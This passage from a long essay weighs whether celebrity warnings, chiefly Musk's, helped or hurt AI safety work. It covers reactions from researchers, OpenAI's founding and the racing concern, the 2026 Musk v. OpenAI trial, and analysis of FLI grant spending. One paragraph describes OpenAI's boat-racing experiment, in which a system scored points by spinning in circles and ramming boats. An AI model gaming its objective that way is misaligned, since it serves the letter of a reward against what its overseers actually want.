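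Such forecasts are hard to get right. According to Metz, LeCun said two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in January 2016 that a machine of that kind was unlikely to exist.

The famous outsiders had not invented their arguments either. Russell, who was well qualified, was making them too, so the outsiders' weak credentials did not make the arguments any weaker. But researchers may well use credentials to decide what to read, and one who knew of the danger only from Musk might never have read Russell.

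### The dinner and the quarrel

LeCun told Metz that Musk said to the others at Zuckerberg's dinner in November 2014, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous". LeCun was recalling the dinner more than three years later, and neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss it in detail.

A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Critics could fairly find this inconsistent. Musk could answer that a self-driving car is a long way from a superintelligence, but he had not drawn that distinction very clearly in the demon speech.

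The dinner does not seem to have driven LeCun away from the subject. He signed the January letter, as did Bengio, Etzioni, Horvitz, Chris Bishop of Microsoft and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. Korbonits (2015), in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*, listed them as proof that serious people stood behind it. When Popular Science asked LeCun about Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, he called it "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted", a fairly gentle response given that he had tried and failed to persuade Musk two months before.

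LeCun also went to FLI's Asilomar conference in January 2017, as did Etzioni, Hassabis and Musk. Nine panellists there were asked whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until Musk's turn. He said no, and the audience laughed because everyone knew he thought the opposite. By then, researchers who disagreed with Musk could evidently attend a conference with him and laugh at his joke.

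Zuckerberg and Musk quarrelled publicly that summer. In a live video, Zuckerberg called Musk's views on AI "pretty irresponsible" and said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". He thought panic could hold back benefits such as self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

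Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg was a machine learning researcher or advanced the argument, but their quarrel made AI risk look like a feud between billionaires in which people had to take a side. Anyone at Facebook who was privately worried would have found it awkward to speak up, since doing so now meant siding with Musk against Zuckerberg. No Facebook employee is on record as having kept quiet for this reason. Hassabis, who had no need to choose, told Metz in 2018 that he found both men's views extreme.

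### Etzioni's interview

Etzioni's comments to Carmichael are the best evidence for the view that Musk himself was the problem. He called Musk "irresponsible, disingenuous" and compared Musk's way of talking to waving a red cloth in front of a bull. He thought it especially irresponsible for someone building self-driving cars to say that AI would unleash a demon. He added, "I've never heard anybody have anything good to say about Elon Musk."

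In the same interview, Etzioni said that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. He disagreed with many of Bostrom's conclusions but admired his work, and said that Bostrom was "building a serious research center". So Etzioni could respect someone who argued that AI might destroy humanity, if they argued carefully and did not suggest it would happen soon.

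Musk was closer to this position than his speeches implied. Carmichael quotes a Reddit post in which Musk wrote, "The timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned." If he and Etzioni disagreed less about timing than Etzioni supposed, a good part of the hostility came from the way Musk talked. This is about as close as the public statements come to showing that a different messenger would have been better received.

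It is unclear how many researchers shared Etzioni's view. His remark that he never heard a good word about Musk is hearsay, and he admitted that Musk's admirers "might be out there". According to Carmichael's headline, the AI community did not like Musk, but the only other critic he quotes is Stephan Bugaj, the vice-president of creative at a company that makes lifelike robots. Bostrom praised Musk in the same article. Etzioni surveyed AI experts in 2016, but he asked them when superintelligence would arrive, not what they thought of Musk.

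### The messenger, the tone or the claim

Some critics disliked who was speaking or how they spoke, while others thought the danger was unreal or too remote to work on.

| Critic | Main target | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks, 2014 | The claim | Malevolent AI is probably centuries away |
| Yann LeCun, 2014–2015 | The claim at dinner, the tone in print | Musk exaggerated, but people also misread him |
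| Andrew Ng, 2015 | The claim, chiefly its timing | Nobody can usefully work on the problem yet |
| Mustafa Suleyman, 2015 | The tone and the claim | Film plots have taken over, and people will control AI as they do other tools |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2016 | Part of the claim | AI will not suddenly run out of control, but its consequences need discussion |
| ITIF, 2016 | The tone | Frightening language will reduce support for research |
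| Oren Etzioni, after OpenAI's launch | The messenger and the tone | Bostrom's work has merit and Musk's rhetoric does harm |
| Demis Hassabis, undated | The messenger | Famous people should not pronounce on what they do not know |

Those who rejected the claim would probably have rejected it from anyone. In The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*, Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, praised Hawking as a "much-loved international genius" but said he was wrong.

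A debate at an Amazon conference in March 2018 supports the same conclusion. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, warned that a race to build AI might leave too little time to make it safe. "This is something you have made up", Brooks told him, and implied that nobody could prove the argument right or wrong. Etzioni then took the stage and criticised Harris for three minutes. Neither man was more receptive to a different speaker. But Harris was also an outsider, so the debate doesn't show how they would have treated a machine learning researcher who made the same case.

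Celebrity may have done more harm through the questions that reporters asked. Researchers who might have had moderate opinions about long-term safety were instead asked about Musk's demon, and the natural response was to call it nonsense. In his interview with Knight, Bengio was dismissive when asked about the demon and about machines that improve themselves. But when asked whether people should think now about the eventual consequences of AI, he said "Absolutely", though he was more worried about military uses, manipulation and lost jobs than about computers taking over. Readers who saw only the dismissive answers would have taken him for an opponent.

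### Who changed their minds

Bengio later became one of the best-known people to warn about AI, and his views may have started to shift early. A commenter on *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks*, a post about the Knight interview on the forum LessWrong, claimed to be a PhD student in his lab and wrote that Bengio "has moved on this issue". In May 2023 Bengio said that he was "pretty much aligned" with the fears of Hinton, who had just retired from Google to speak more freely. Fortune reported that both men were reacting to the abilities of recent AI systems, and neither credited a celebrity. Bengio had by then joined Musk and Wozniak in calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. He had come to accept much of the claim but still disliked the tone, and thought that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help.

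Others did not change their views. The headline of Confino's *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'* (September 2023) quotes Suleyman, who had also called the subject a "distraction" eight years earlier in Business Insider's *Google*. Ng still considered talk of extinction vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). TIME's *Yann LeCun* noted that LeCun has compared existential fears to an "apocalyptic cult". Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) reported that he still doubted that larger language models would lead to superintelligence.

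Hassabis is harder to count as a convert. He told Axios (2025) that a race to build AI makes it harder to keep safe, but he was already asking people to take safety seriously before the celebrities' warnings became a nuisance to him.

LeCun and Ng kept disputing the danger long after the headlines of 2015, which suggests that Musk's manner was never their main reason. Bengio and Hinton came to take the danger seriously despite those headlines, so any irritation the celebrities caused them did not last. But they were eminent enough to take up an embarrassing subject whenever they liked. A doctoral student choosing a topic in 2015 had more to lose from colleagues' jokes about the Terminator, and if she chose something else, nobody would have interviewed her about why.

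## The case that Musk's involvement did lasting harm

Some people in AI safety object less to what Musk said than to his helping to start OpenAI in December 2015. Researchers can get over his remark about demons, but OpenAI became one of the world's most valuable AI companies, and its critics believe that it brought dangerous AI closer and made everyone else hurry. If they are right, the damage could easily exceed any good the celebrity messengers did. Among those messengers, this criticism applies only to Musk, because Hawking, Gates and Wozniak did not found AI laboratories.

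According to critics, Musk came to believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and people in AI safety welcomed him as an ally. He also distrusted Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, and its co-founder Larry Page, so he helped create a rival. They argue that until then, the few people trying to build human-level AI had taken the danger fairly seriously and might have agreed to go slowly when the time came. Once two well-funded laboratories were competing, in their view, neither could slow down without letting the other get ahead.

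### Why Musk helped to found OpenAI

Musk explained his motives to a jury in April 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California. Gold, Delouya and Maruf, in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, reported that he said Page had helped to inspire the company. Musk said Page was not "sufficiently caring about AI safety" and had called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI. He wanted an open-source non-profit as "some sort of counterpoint" to Google. According to AP, he told the court that Google then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent".

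Musk had a strong reason to tell the story this way, since his case depended on persuading jurors that he had funded a charity and that others had stolen it. But he and Sam Altman had said much the same when OpenAI launched, long before the lawsuit. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes a joint interview in which Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman said that everyone should be able to use the technology, not "just Google".

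Other accounts agree that safety was the subject. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled many dinners about AI in 2015, particularly that summer, and said Musk was at many of them. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, told Persuasion that the early talks between Altman and Musk were all about being more responsible than DeepMind, which he called a "competitive safety thing". The phrase suggests how good intentions could start a race, because a lab that believes it is more careful than its rival has a reason to finish first.

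None of this required Musk to warn anyone in public. He was involved in AI before his famous tweet, having invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. He could have quarrelled with Page in private and still started a laboratory. The public warnings may have helped him recruit people who shared his fears, but his convictions and wealth explain OpenAI better than his speeches do.

### Yudkowsky's version

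Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, has made the charge most forcefully. In a 2021 Twitter thread about the social status of billionaires, he wrote that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He claimed that nobody involved had done anything else of comparable importance, and that the net effect of their lives was their share of the damage, "plus a rounding error". He thought the launch had ruined a "nascent spirit of cooperation".

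He gave a fuller account on a cryptocurrency podcast in 2023. He recalled a conference about the risk of an AI disaster, evidently the one in Puerto Rico, where Musk's attendance made him hope that powerful people had finally noticed the problem. He said the result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". Using Musk's own image, he said that summoning a demon is easy and summoning an angel is much harder, and that Musk had responded by putting a summoning circle in every household.

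Yudkowsky also theorized that Musk chose a project that sounded like openness and faster technology because his friends were calling him a Luddite for worrying about AI. If so, mockery of the warnings would have helped shape OpenAI, and the warnings would be partly to blame for it. But Yudkowsky offered no evidence, and Musk gave a simpler explanation, that he wanted the opposite of Google, which was a closed, for-profit company.

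The link between the conference and OpenAI is also weak. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, were both in San Juan that January, and Musk testified that he was instrumental in recruiting Sutskever. But this doesn't show that they planned anything there, and most of the dinners Altman remembered took place months later.

In 2025 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Ezra Klein that on the day of the launch he understood that humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this" (quoted in Markowitz, *Will AI save us or destroy us?*). By the time of that interview he had been deeply pessimistic for years. TIME (2023) reported that in April 2022 he announced a new mission for MIRI, "Death With Dignity", and put the chances of human survival at 0%. Someone who expects everyone to die has reason to search the past for the moment when things went wrong, and may make too much of one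 event.

But Alexander made much of this criticism within a week of OpenAI's announcement, so it cannot all be hindsight. His essay appeared on 17 December 2015 on the website of FLI, which was still spending Musk's $10 million.

### How a second laboratory could make AI less safe

Alexander imagined a race to build AI between Dr Good, who will test hers until she is confident it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr Amoral wins any fair race. Dr Good's best hope is that the cleverest researchers understand the danger and join her team, which would give her a head start. But if she publishes her work as she goes, Dr Amoral can copy it, skip the tests and switch his machine on.

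A rival that copies nothing can still pressure a laboratory to cut testing short. A laboratory that is two years ahead of everyone else can spend a year on testing and still be first. If a competitor is only three months behind, a year of testing gives up the lead, so both laboratories will be tempted to test for only a few weeks.

People who debated Yudkowsky's thread in 2021 added more specific complaints. They argued that a single leading laboratory could decide on its own to be cautious, but two would have to agree. They also said that OpenAI had encouraged a belief that AI researchers ought to share everything, which would make it harder for any laboratory to keep a dangerous discovery private. Their other complaint was that OpenAI had encouraged other companies to build language models by showing publicly how the models improve as they get larger.

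Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of the danger. Musk and Altman talked mainly about one company controlling a very powerful AI, a risk that more laboratories would reduce. Alexander and Yudkowsky thought it more likely that nobody would be able to control such an AI, so each new laboratory would add another place where an accident could happen. When the interviewer asked whether OpenAI might end up helping a "Dr Evil", Altman answered that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander replied that a villain controlling a superintelligence would be cause for celebration, because it would show that someone could control one.

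Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made the most sense if AI improved slowly and stayed manageable. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which a machine goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human ability in perhaps a month. Progress since 2015 has been fast, but it has taken years and happened at several companies at once, which is so far closer to his slow case. We can infer little from this about whether people will be able to control later systems.

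His main fear, that OpenAI would give its discoveries to the most careless person in the world, came true only in part. Gold and her colleagues noted that OpenAI has largely moved away from open source since it created a for-profit subsidiary. But this change strengthens the complaint about competition. OpenAI argued in its defence that a traditional non-profit could not realistically have raised the money that advanced AI requires (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). If so, any serious counterweight to Google would eventually have needed large investors, who expect products and profits, and Musk's plan for a charity that could stand up to Google may never have been workable.

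### Would there have been a race anyway?

The best reply to Yudkowsky also comes from Alexander's essay. People in the field had given Alexander the impression that competition was already "heating up", with several teams moving faster than anyone expected. To him, OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by people who had concluded that they had to compete to have any influence. If that impression was right, the spirit of cooperation was failing before Musk and Altman announced OpenAI.

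It is also unclear who had been cooperating. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, objected to the claim that everyone in the early 2010s was trying to avoid an AI race. The reader asked who "everyone" was, and ruled out the chip-maker Nvidia, the big internet companies and the universities. The reader thought people worried about AI risk greatly overestimated how well known they had been. Facebook and Baidu were hiring leading AI researchers by 2014, and neither had promised to hold back. The cooperation that Yudkowsky mourned probably existed among a few dozen people, some of them at DeepMind, and it might not have survived the first product that made a lot of money.

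But even if a race was bound to happen, it could have happened later. One critic of OpenAI in the 2021 debate accepted that other laboratories would probably have appeared, and argued only that OpenAI had made the race happen sooner. Two extra years would have been valuable to a small field trying to solve a hard technical problem, though nobody knows whether OpenAI brought the race forward by two years, five or none.

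The case also depends on how much of OpenAI was Musk's doing. IBTimes' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts his contribution at $38 million. He left the board in 2018, after Altman and two other founders rejected his proposal to take control of the organisation or fold it into Tesla. ChatGPT, which did more than anything else to set off the commercial race, came out four years later.

Musk said at the trial that he had come up with the idea and name for OpenAI, recruited the key people and provided the first money. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk had only dropped in from time to time with advice, and had "occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough". The more credit Musk claimed for OpenAI, the more of Yudkowsky's blame he would have to accept, so Savitt was unintentionally defending him by playing down his role. But if Savitt was right about the yelling,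 Musk was pressing for speed at a laboratory he had founded because he was afraid of AI. A lawyer's opening argument is not evidence, so this detail needs some caution.

Others besides Musk responded to these fears by building AI. Mallaby pointed out that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, had met at a lecture on safety. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, repeated a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that worry about AI risk had done much to bring about both DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger was unsure whether this was true and, if so, whether it was bad. If it is true, Yudkowsky's accusation also applies to everyone, himself included, who spread the arguments that had alarmed Musk.

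### What OpenAI did for safety

OpenAI's defenders can point to the people it hired. Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky has called the main technical voice opposing his views, worked on alignment there for several years. By one account, Christiano attended an early dinner about founding the laboratory, along with Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who also went on to work on safety at OpenAI. So Musk and Altman consulted at least some people who took the problem seriously. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, which it probably would not have done if it had thought the launch was a catastrophe.

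Some of OpenAI's work was useful to the cause. Metz described an experiment in which OpenAI trained a system to win as many points as it could in a boat-racing video game. The system found that it could score by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Bostrom had warned that a machine might do what someone asked rather than what they wanted, and this was a small, harmless example that any machine learning researcher could understand. Metz added that by 2018 OpenAI and DeepMind both had groups working on safety.

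The critics answer that these researchers could have done the same work at DeepMind. Christiano, Olah and Amodei had all left OpenAI by 2021, and Olah and Amodei helped found Anthropic. OpenAI trained a generation of safety researchers, but it also added a third laboratory to the race.

Some people in AI safety also think OpenAI's products helped by giving the public something concrete to argue about. A chatbot that is useful and often wrong makes it easier to imagine a more powerful system going wrong. OpenAI had also built some of the most impressive AI systems that alarmed Hinton and Bengio in 2023. The race may have brought the danger closer while persuading two of the field's most respected scientists that it was real. Whether that did more good than harm depends on how much can still be done with their support.

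### The cost of attacking an ally

In another reply to Yudkowsky, a participant in the 2021 debate criticized his manner, writing that both his thread and a post taking up his complaint were probably harmful to AI safety. OpenAI was one of the leading laboratories and Musk was potentially one of the largest private funders, so the cause needed their cooperation. An offhand insult could damage that cooperation as much as a careful criticism could, but was much less likely to change anyone's mind. Others worried that Musk would become more stubborn, and suggested that someone who knew him should simply talk to him.

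AI researchers had made a similar complaint about Musk, who had spoken of demons to people whose help the cause needed. Now Yudkowsky, one of the cause's founders, was telling Musk that his life's work was a rounding error. Anyone who thinks Musk's rhetoric did harm should accept that Yudkowsky's could have too.

But politeness can also do harm. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to DeepMind wrote that insiders with a bad impression of the company felt unable to speak freely. A current employee of more than five years thought such conversations should be public, despite often feeling anxious about them. If everyone had stayed tactful to preserve good relations, people deciding whether to work at OpenAI or fund it would have heard mostly from its admirers. Yudkowsky's argument would probably have been more persuasive if he had made it without judging anyone's life.

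### The 2026 trial

In 2024 Musk sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the company and its partner Microsoft, accusing them of enriching themselves by abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. OpenAI replied that he wanted to hamper a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. The trial produced sworn testimony about 2015, but much of it came from people with a lot of money at stake.

Musk's lawyers called Stuart Russell as an expert witness, at $5,000 an hour. AP reported his view that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at many tasks, would have a very big advantage and keep pulling further ahead. He thought the resulting "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. Russell had worried about AI long before he testified, so his fee is little reason to doubt him. His testimony supports the claim that racing is dangerous,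 but it does not show that OpenAI started the race, and it applies equally to xAI.

While the jury was out of the room, the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, remarked that despite all his talk of danger, Musk was himself building a company "in the exact same space". She had already warned the lawyers that the trial was not about AI safety. Each side still accused the other throughout of not caring enough about AI safety, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

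Brockman testified that Musk had wanted sole control of OpenAI. He recalled that at one meeting Musk at first seemed willing to let Altman be chief executive, but then "said people needed to know he was in charge". Musk's side made the same accusation against Altman. Still, Brockman's account fits Musk's proposals of early 2018, and it weakens the idea that Musk mainly objected to any one person or company controlling AI.

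On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected the suit after less than two hours. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explained that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission. The jury found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the deadlines, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim.

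Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. An appeal that IBTimes reported that summer was in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres. Nobody at the trial had to prove that OpenAI made AI more or less dangerous, so the verdict supports neither Yudkowsky nor his opponents.

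### A messenger who builds what he warns about

Musk's conduct could also have hurt the cause by making his warnings harder to believe. A listener who hears that AI may kill everyone, and then sees the speaker building it, may decide that he doesn't mean it or that he wants to slow down his competitors. A more charitable explanation is that he thinks somebody will build it regardless and trusts himself more than the others. That position is coherent, but it takes more explaining than fits in a headline.

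A little of this was visible by the end of 2015. Musk had asked LeCun by phone for Tesla recruits only weeks after the dinner at Zuckerberg's house. But few members of the public would have known about the call, and OpenAI presented itself as a response to Musk's fears.

The contradictions became more obvious later. At FLI's conference in January 2017, someone asked Musk how society could live alongside superintelligence, and he answered that people needed a direct connection between their brains and their machines. A few months afterwards he unveiled Neuralink, a company with $100 million to develop such a connection. Tesla hired Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher, from OpenAI while Musk was still on OpenAI's board. In 2018, after two fatal crashes involving Tesla's self-driving technology, he scolded reporters for ignoring the deaths it could prevent. Metz called him an "imperfect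 messenger".

xAI made the problem much worse. Musk launched it in 2023, the same year that he signed the call for a pause on the most powerful AI systems. He has since merged it with SpaceX. Even people who accept his reasons for founding OpenAI would find it difficult to describe xAI as a check on a single dominant company, because by then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already competing with each other.

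Musk's politics may have done further harm. He spent heavily to help elect Donald Trump in 2024, and in 2025 he led the new administration's cuts to federal spending and staff. His politics had already affected coverage of his AI plans. A headline that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten described him as "Fighting 'Woke AI'" with a rival to OpenAI. At the trial, his own lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that everybody had an opinion of Musk and that not every opinion was good.

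All this could have either weakened or strengthened public concern about AI safety. Some Americans who dislike Musk may dismiss a danger they associate with him, while some of his admirers may take it more seriously than they would have from a professor. To test this fairly, researchers could show similar groups the same warning, with Musk's name on it for only some of them, and compare their answers. They would also have to account for the other famous messengers. By 2023 a newcomer to the subject was at least as likely to hear about it from Hinton or Bengio, so Musk's reputation probably mattered less to the cause than it would have in 2015.

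Nobody at FLI could have foreseen xAI or Musk's role in the Trump administration when they invited him to Puerto Rico. Both matter in judging the eventual harm of his involvement, but neither is a reason to think the invitation was foolish. OpenAI was easier to foresee. Musk had already responded to his worries about AI by investing in DeepMind and Vicarious, partly to keep an eye on them. He had much more money to spend, and his new allies could have guessed that he might next want a laboratory of his own.

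## Whether the money depended on famous names

In January 2015, Musk gave FLI $10 million, which by the best available estimate was more than five times what the whole field of AI safety spent in 2014. None of the other celebrity messengers contributed to the grants it funded. If that gift explains most of the field's later growth, Musk helped the cause a good deal, though perhaps more through his money than through anything he said.

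### The gift and the grants

FLI planned to award $6 million of the gift in a first round, and Musk required it to pay the money out at $2 million a year for three years. Early in 2015 it invited proposals for research projects by individuals or small teams, and for new centres for AI policy and forecasting. GiveWell reported that FLI received over 300 applications, for nearly $100 million in total. Far more people were willing to do the work than FLI could pay, although this does not mean that 300 teams were worried about superintelligence, since researchers apply for all sorts of grants.

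FLI announced the winners on 1 July. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) listed some of the 37 projects, which were to share about $7 million. Three teams would develop ways for AI systems to learn what people want by observing their behavior. Thomas Dietterich would study how a learning system could recognize situations its designers had not anticipated. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI would work on keeping superintelligent systems' interests aligned with human values. Other grants went to research on the economic effects of AI and on human control of weapons, so a good part of the money supported work that did not depend on any view about superintelligence.

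One grant was for a summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. The organisers' proposal, in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, promised an informed discussion in place of the media's "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts". Musk, whose earlier remark about demons had led to some of those accounts, helped pay for the summit.

The largest grant was worth $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). It almost certainly funded a joint policy centre run by FHI in Oxford and CSER in Cambridge, which were to receive £1 million between them. More than a fifth of the $7 million therefore went to two institutes that were already part of the cause.

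### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Musk gave $6 million, and the Open Philanthropy Project added $1,186,000. At the time, GiveWell ran Open Philanthropy jointly with the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The two donations come to about $7.19 million, which fits the total FLI announced. FLI's later record of the programme lists $6.5 million, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

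Open Philanthropy explained that its staff had read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave FLI rejecting a number of promising ones. They also wanted the field's first formal call for proposals to go well, and they feared that talented applicants who were turned down might lose interest in AI safety.

Musk's payment rule was another reason. If FLI had spent $500,000 of the first year's $2 million on one-year projects, $500,000 would have gone unclaimed in each of the next two years, and FLI could have awarded only $5 million of its $6 million. Open Philanthropy's money had no such rule and could pay for the shorter projects. Its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

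Their account is mostly complimentary, and FLI's staff reviewed it before publication, but they do criticize FLI for leading them to expect significantly more very strong proposals than they found. The fuller version, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), also discloses many personal ties between the donors and the applicants. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to work for GiveWell, and Soares shared a house with two of GiveWell's analysts, so they didn't need a celebrity to introduce them.

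### What the field was spending

Farquhar's 2017 review, which AI Impacts republished, is the main source for the field's total spending. These figures come from the full table in the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) version.

| Spending on AI safety, $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Technical research at companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
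| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

Farquhar counted organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If an organisation also did other things, he estimated what share of its work was relevant. He tried to record money when people spent it rather than when a donor announced it. He left out computer scientists who were making software more reliable for other reasons, even if their results might one day help.

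Farquhar's starting figure of $1.75 million is believable. FHI and MIRI did almost all the spending in 2014, and GiveWell separately put FHI's budget at about $1 million for 2013 and MIRI's revenue at $1.24 million for 2014. Together these come to somewhat more than Farquhar's figure, as expected, because FHI also studied other risks.

The later figures are less reliable, especially for companies. Farquhar asked around about how much time their researchers spent on safety, then assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. His $0.70 million for 2015 therefore equals little more than two full-time researchers, and his $1.60 million for 2016 about five. He warned that a researcher who left a poorly funded non-profit for OpenAI might cost roughly ten times as much in his figures without doing ten times as much good. He also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016,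 but his table shows growth of about 60%.

FLI paid for the project that produced the review, so Farquhar had some reason to judge its grants favorably. But he did not credit them with the growth in 2015.

### How much of the growth came from the grants

AI safety spending nearly doubled in 2015, the year of Musk's gift to FLI, but Farquhar credited the increase to MIRI's growth and the first researchers at companies. He assumed that FLI's grantees spent none of their money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because universities take months to process a grant.

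Counting grantees' 2015 spending as zero is a simplification, since FLI expected most projects to start by that September. But correcting the figure would not make the grants the cause of the doubling. Non-profits and companies each spent $0.70 million more than in 2014, and strategy work accounts for the remaining $0.13 million of the increase. Any spending by grantees in 2015 would be in addition to these amounts.

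The grants matter much more in 2016. The following arithmetic applies Farquhar's schedule to FLI's recorded total; neither he nor FLI published the result.

Grant spending in 2016: 37% × $6.5 million ≈ $2.4 million

Rise in yearly spending since 2014: $6.56 million − $1.75 million = $4.81 million

Share of the rise: $2.4 million ÷ $4.81 million ≈ 50%

The grants account for about half of the growth over two years. Musk's share is smaller, because the $6.5 million presumably includes money from Open Philanthropy. He supplied about five-sixths of the original funding, so his part of the 2016 spending would be about $2 million, or roughly two-fifths of the growth.

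Farquhar may also have counted less than $2.4 million of grant spending as AI safety, since some projects were about jobs or weapons. As a rough check, his table lists $1.58 million for university research, ethics and outreach, all new in 2016. He put the Oxford-Cambridge centre under FHI's strategy work, and 37% of its $1.5 million adds $0.56 million. If FLI's grants paid for nearly all of this, they come to about $2.1 million, or 44% of the growth. If the true total was the $7.19 million originally pledged, the share is 55%, which is still fairly close to half.

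But Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that other funders would have supported some of these projects without FLI, though it doubted that most would have found the money. If a third had found it, the grants would explain only about a third of the growth, which is still a lot for one programme in its first full year.

### Open Philanthropy's change of mind

Open Philanthropy later gave far more to AI safety than it contributed to the 2015 grants. By a rough count of its published grants, it gave about $73 million in 2022, roughly eleven times Farquhar's estimate for the whole field in 2016. If famous names brought Open Philanthropy into the field, that would be worth far more than Musk's gift.

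In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, described how he changed his mind about MIRI's arguments. He had known them since 2007 and found them interesting, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them. He took this as a sign that the experts had strong objections they had not bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and began to suspect that their colleagues were uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious.

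The celebrities did not start Karnofsky's inquiry into AI safety. His staff began looking into the subject in January 2014, months before Hawking's op-ed. By June, before Musk's first tweet about Bostrom's book, Karnofsky was writing that he hoped to make the subject a priority if his suspicion proved right.

Famous names may have helped secure the money. Karnofsky wrote that the biggest change in his thinking came from the reception of *Superintelligence*, which he had expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss. He first listed the positive attention the book had received, "including from public figures". He then wrote that Russell agreed there was a real problem, and that the published criticisms, including those from AI researchers, were unconvincing. The Puerto Rico conference later persuaded him that there were no strong hidden objections.

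Publicity was useful to Karnofsky, who had been waiting for objections, because it gave experts a reason to state them. Musk's praise probably led more experts to respond to the book, and Karnofsky found their replies weak. But this is an inference. He gave more space to researchers' opinions than to famous people's, and his original complaint was about a lack of experts, which neither Musk nor Hawking could supply.

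The article *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the celebrities a larger role. It describes AI risk as an obsession of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, until Musk and Hawking brought it mainstream attention. That may be true of the wider public, but Karnofsky had heard the arguments from effective altruists years earlier, and he wrote that his growing respect for their community was one reason he took the arguments more seriously.

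Musk's money could also have discouraged Open Philanthropy, which looks for causes that other donors neglect, from funding AI safety. In March 2015, it was unsure what would be left to fund after his $10 million. Its top priority was preparing for pandemics and biological attacks, and AI was in the group below, along with subjects such as geomagnetic storms.

Working on FLI's grants seems to have resolved the doubt. In a later progress report, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had spent a lot of time on the FLI grant and had since raised the priority of AI risk. In another, it said the work had led it to think the cause might justify a full-time employee. It took on Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the grants, for a trial period. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million to launch a centre under Russell at Berkeley. The Lifeboat Foundation, which reposted the article on donors, put Open Philanthropy's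 giving on AI risk up to that October at around $7.5 million.

Musk's gift may have been most valuable because it gave Open Philanthropy, a richer and more patient donor, real proposals to read while it was interested but undecided. Open Philanthropy would probably have started funding this work eventually, because Karnofsky had long been thinking about the subject, but perhaps a year or two later.

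In May 2016 GiveWell's co-founder Karnofsky wrote that attempts to draw attention to AI risk had partly contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which might lead to premature regulation and turn researchers against the subject. He also listed attention from "high-profile people" among the reasons to doubt that the cause was still neglected. He backed the cause anyway, which suggests that celebrity was not the main attraction.

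### MIRI's donors and the Leverhulme Trust

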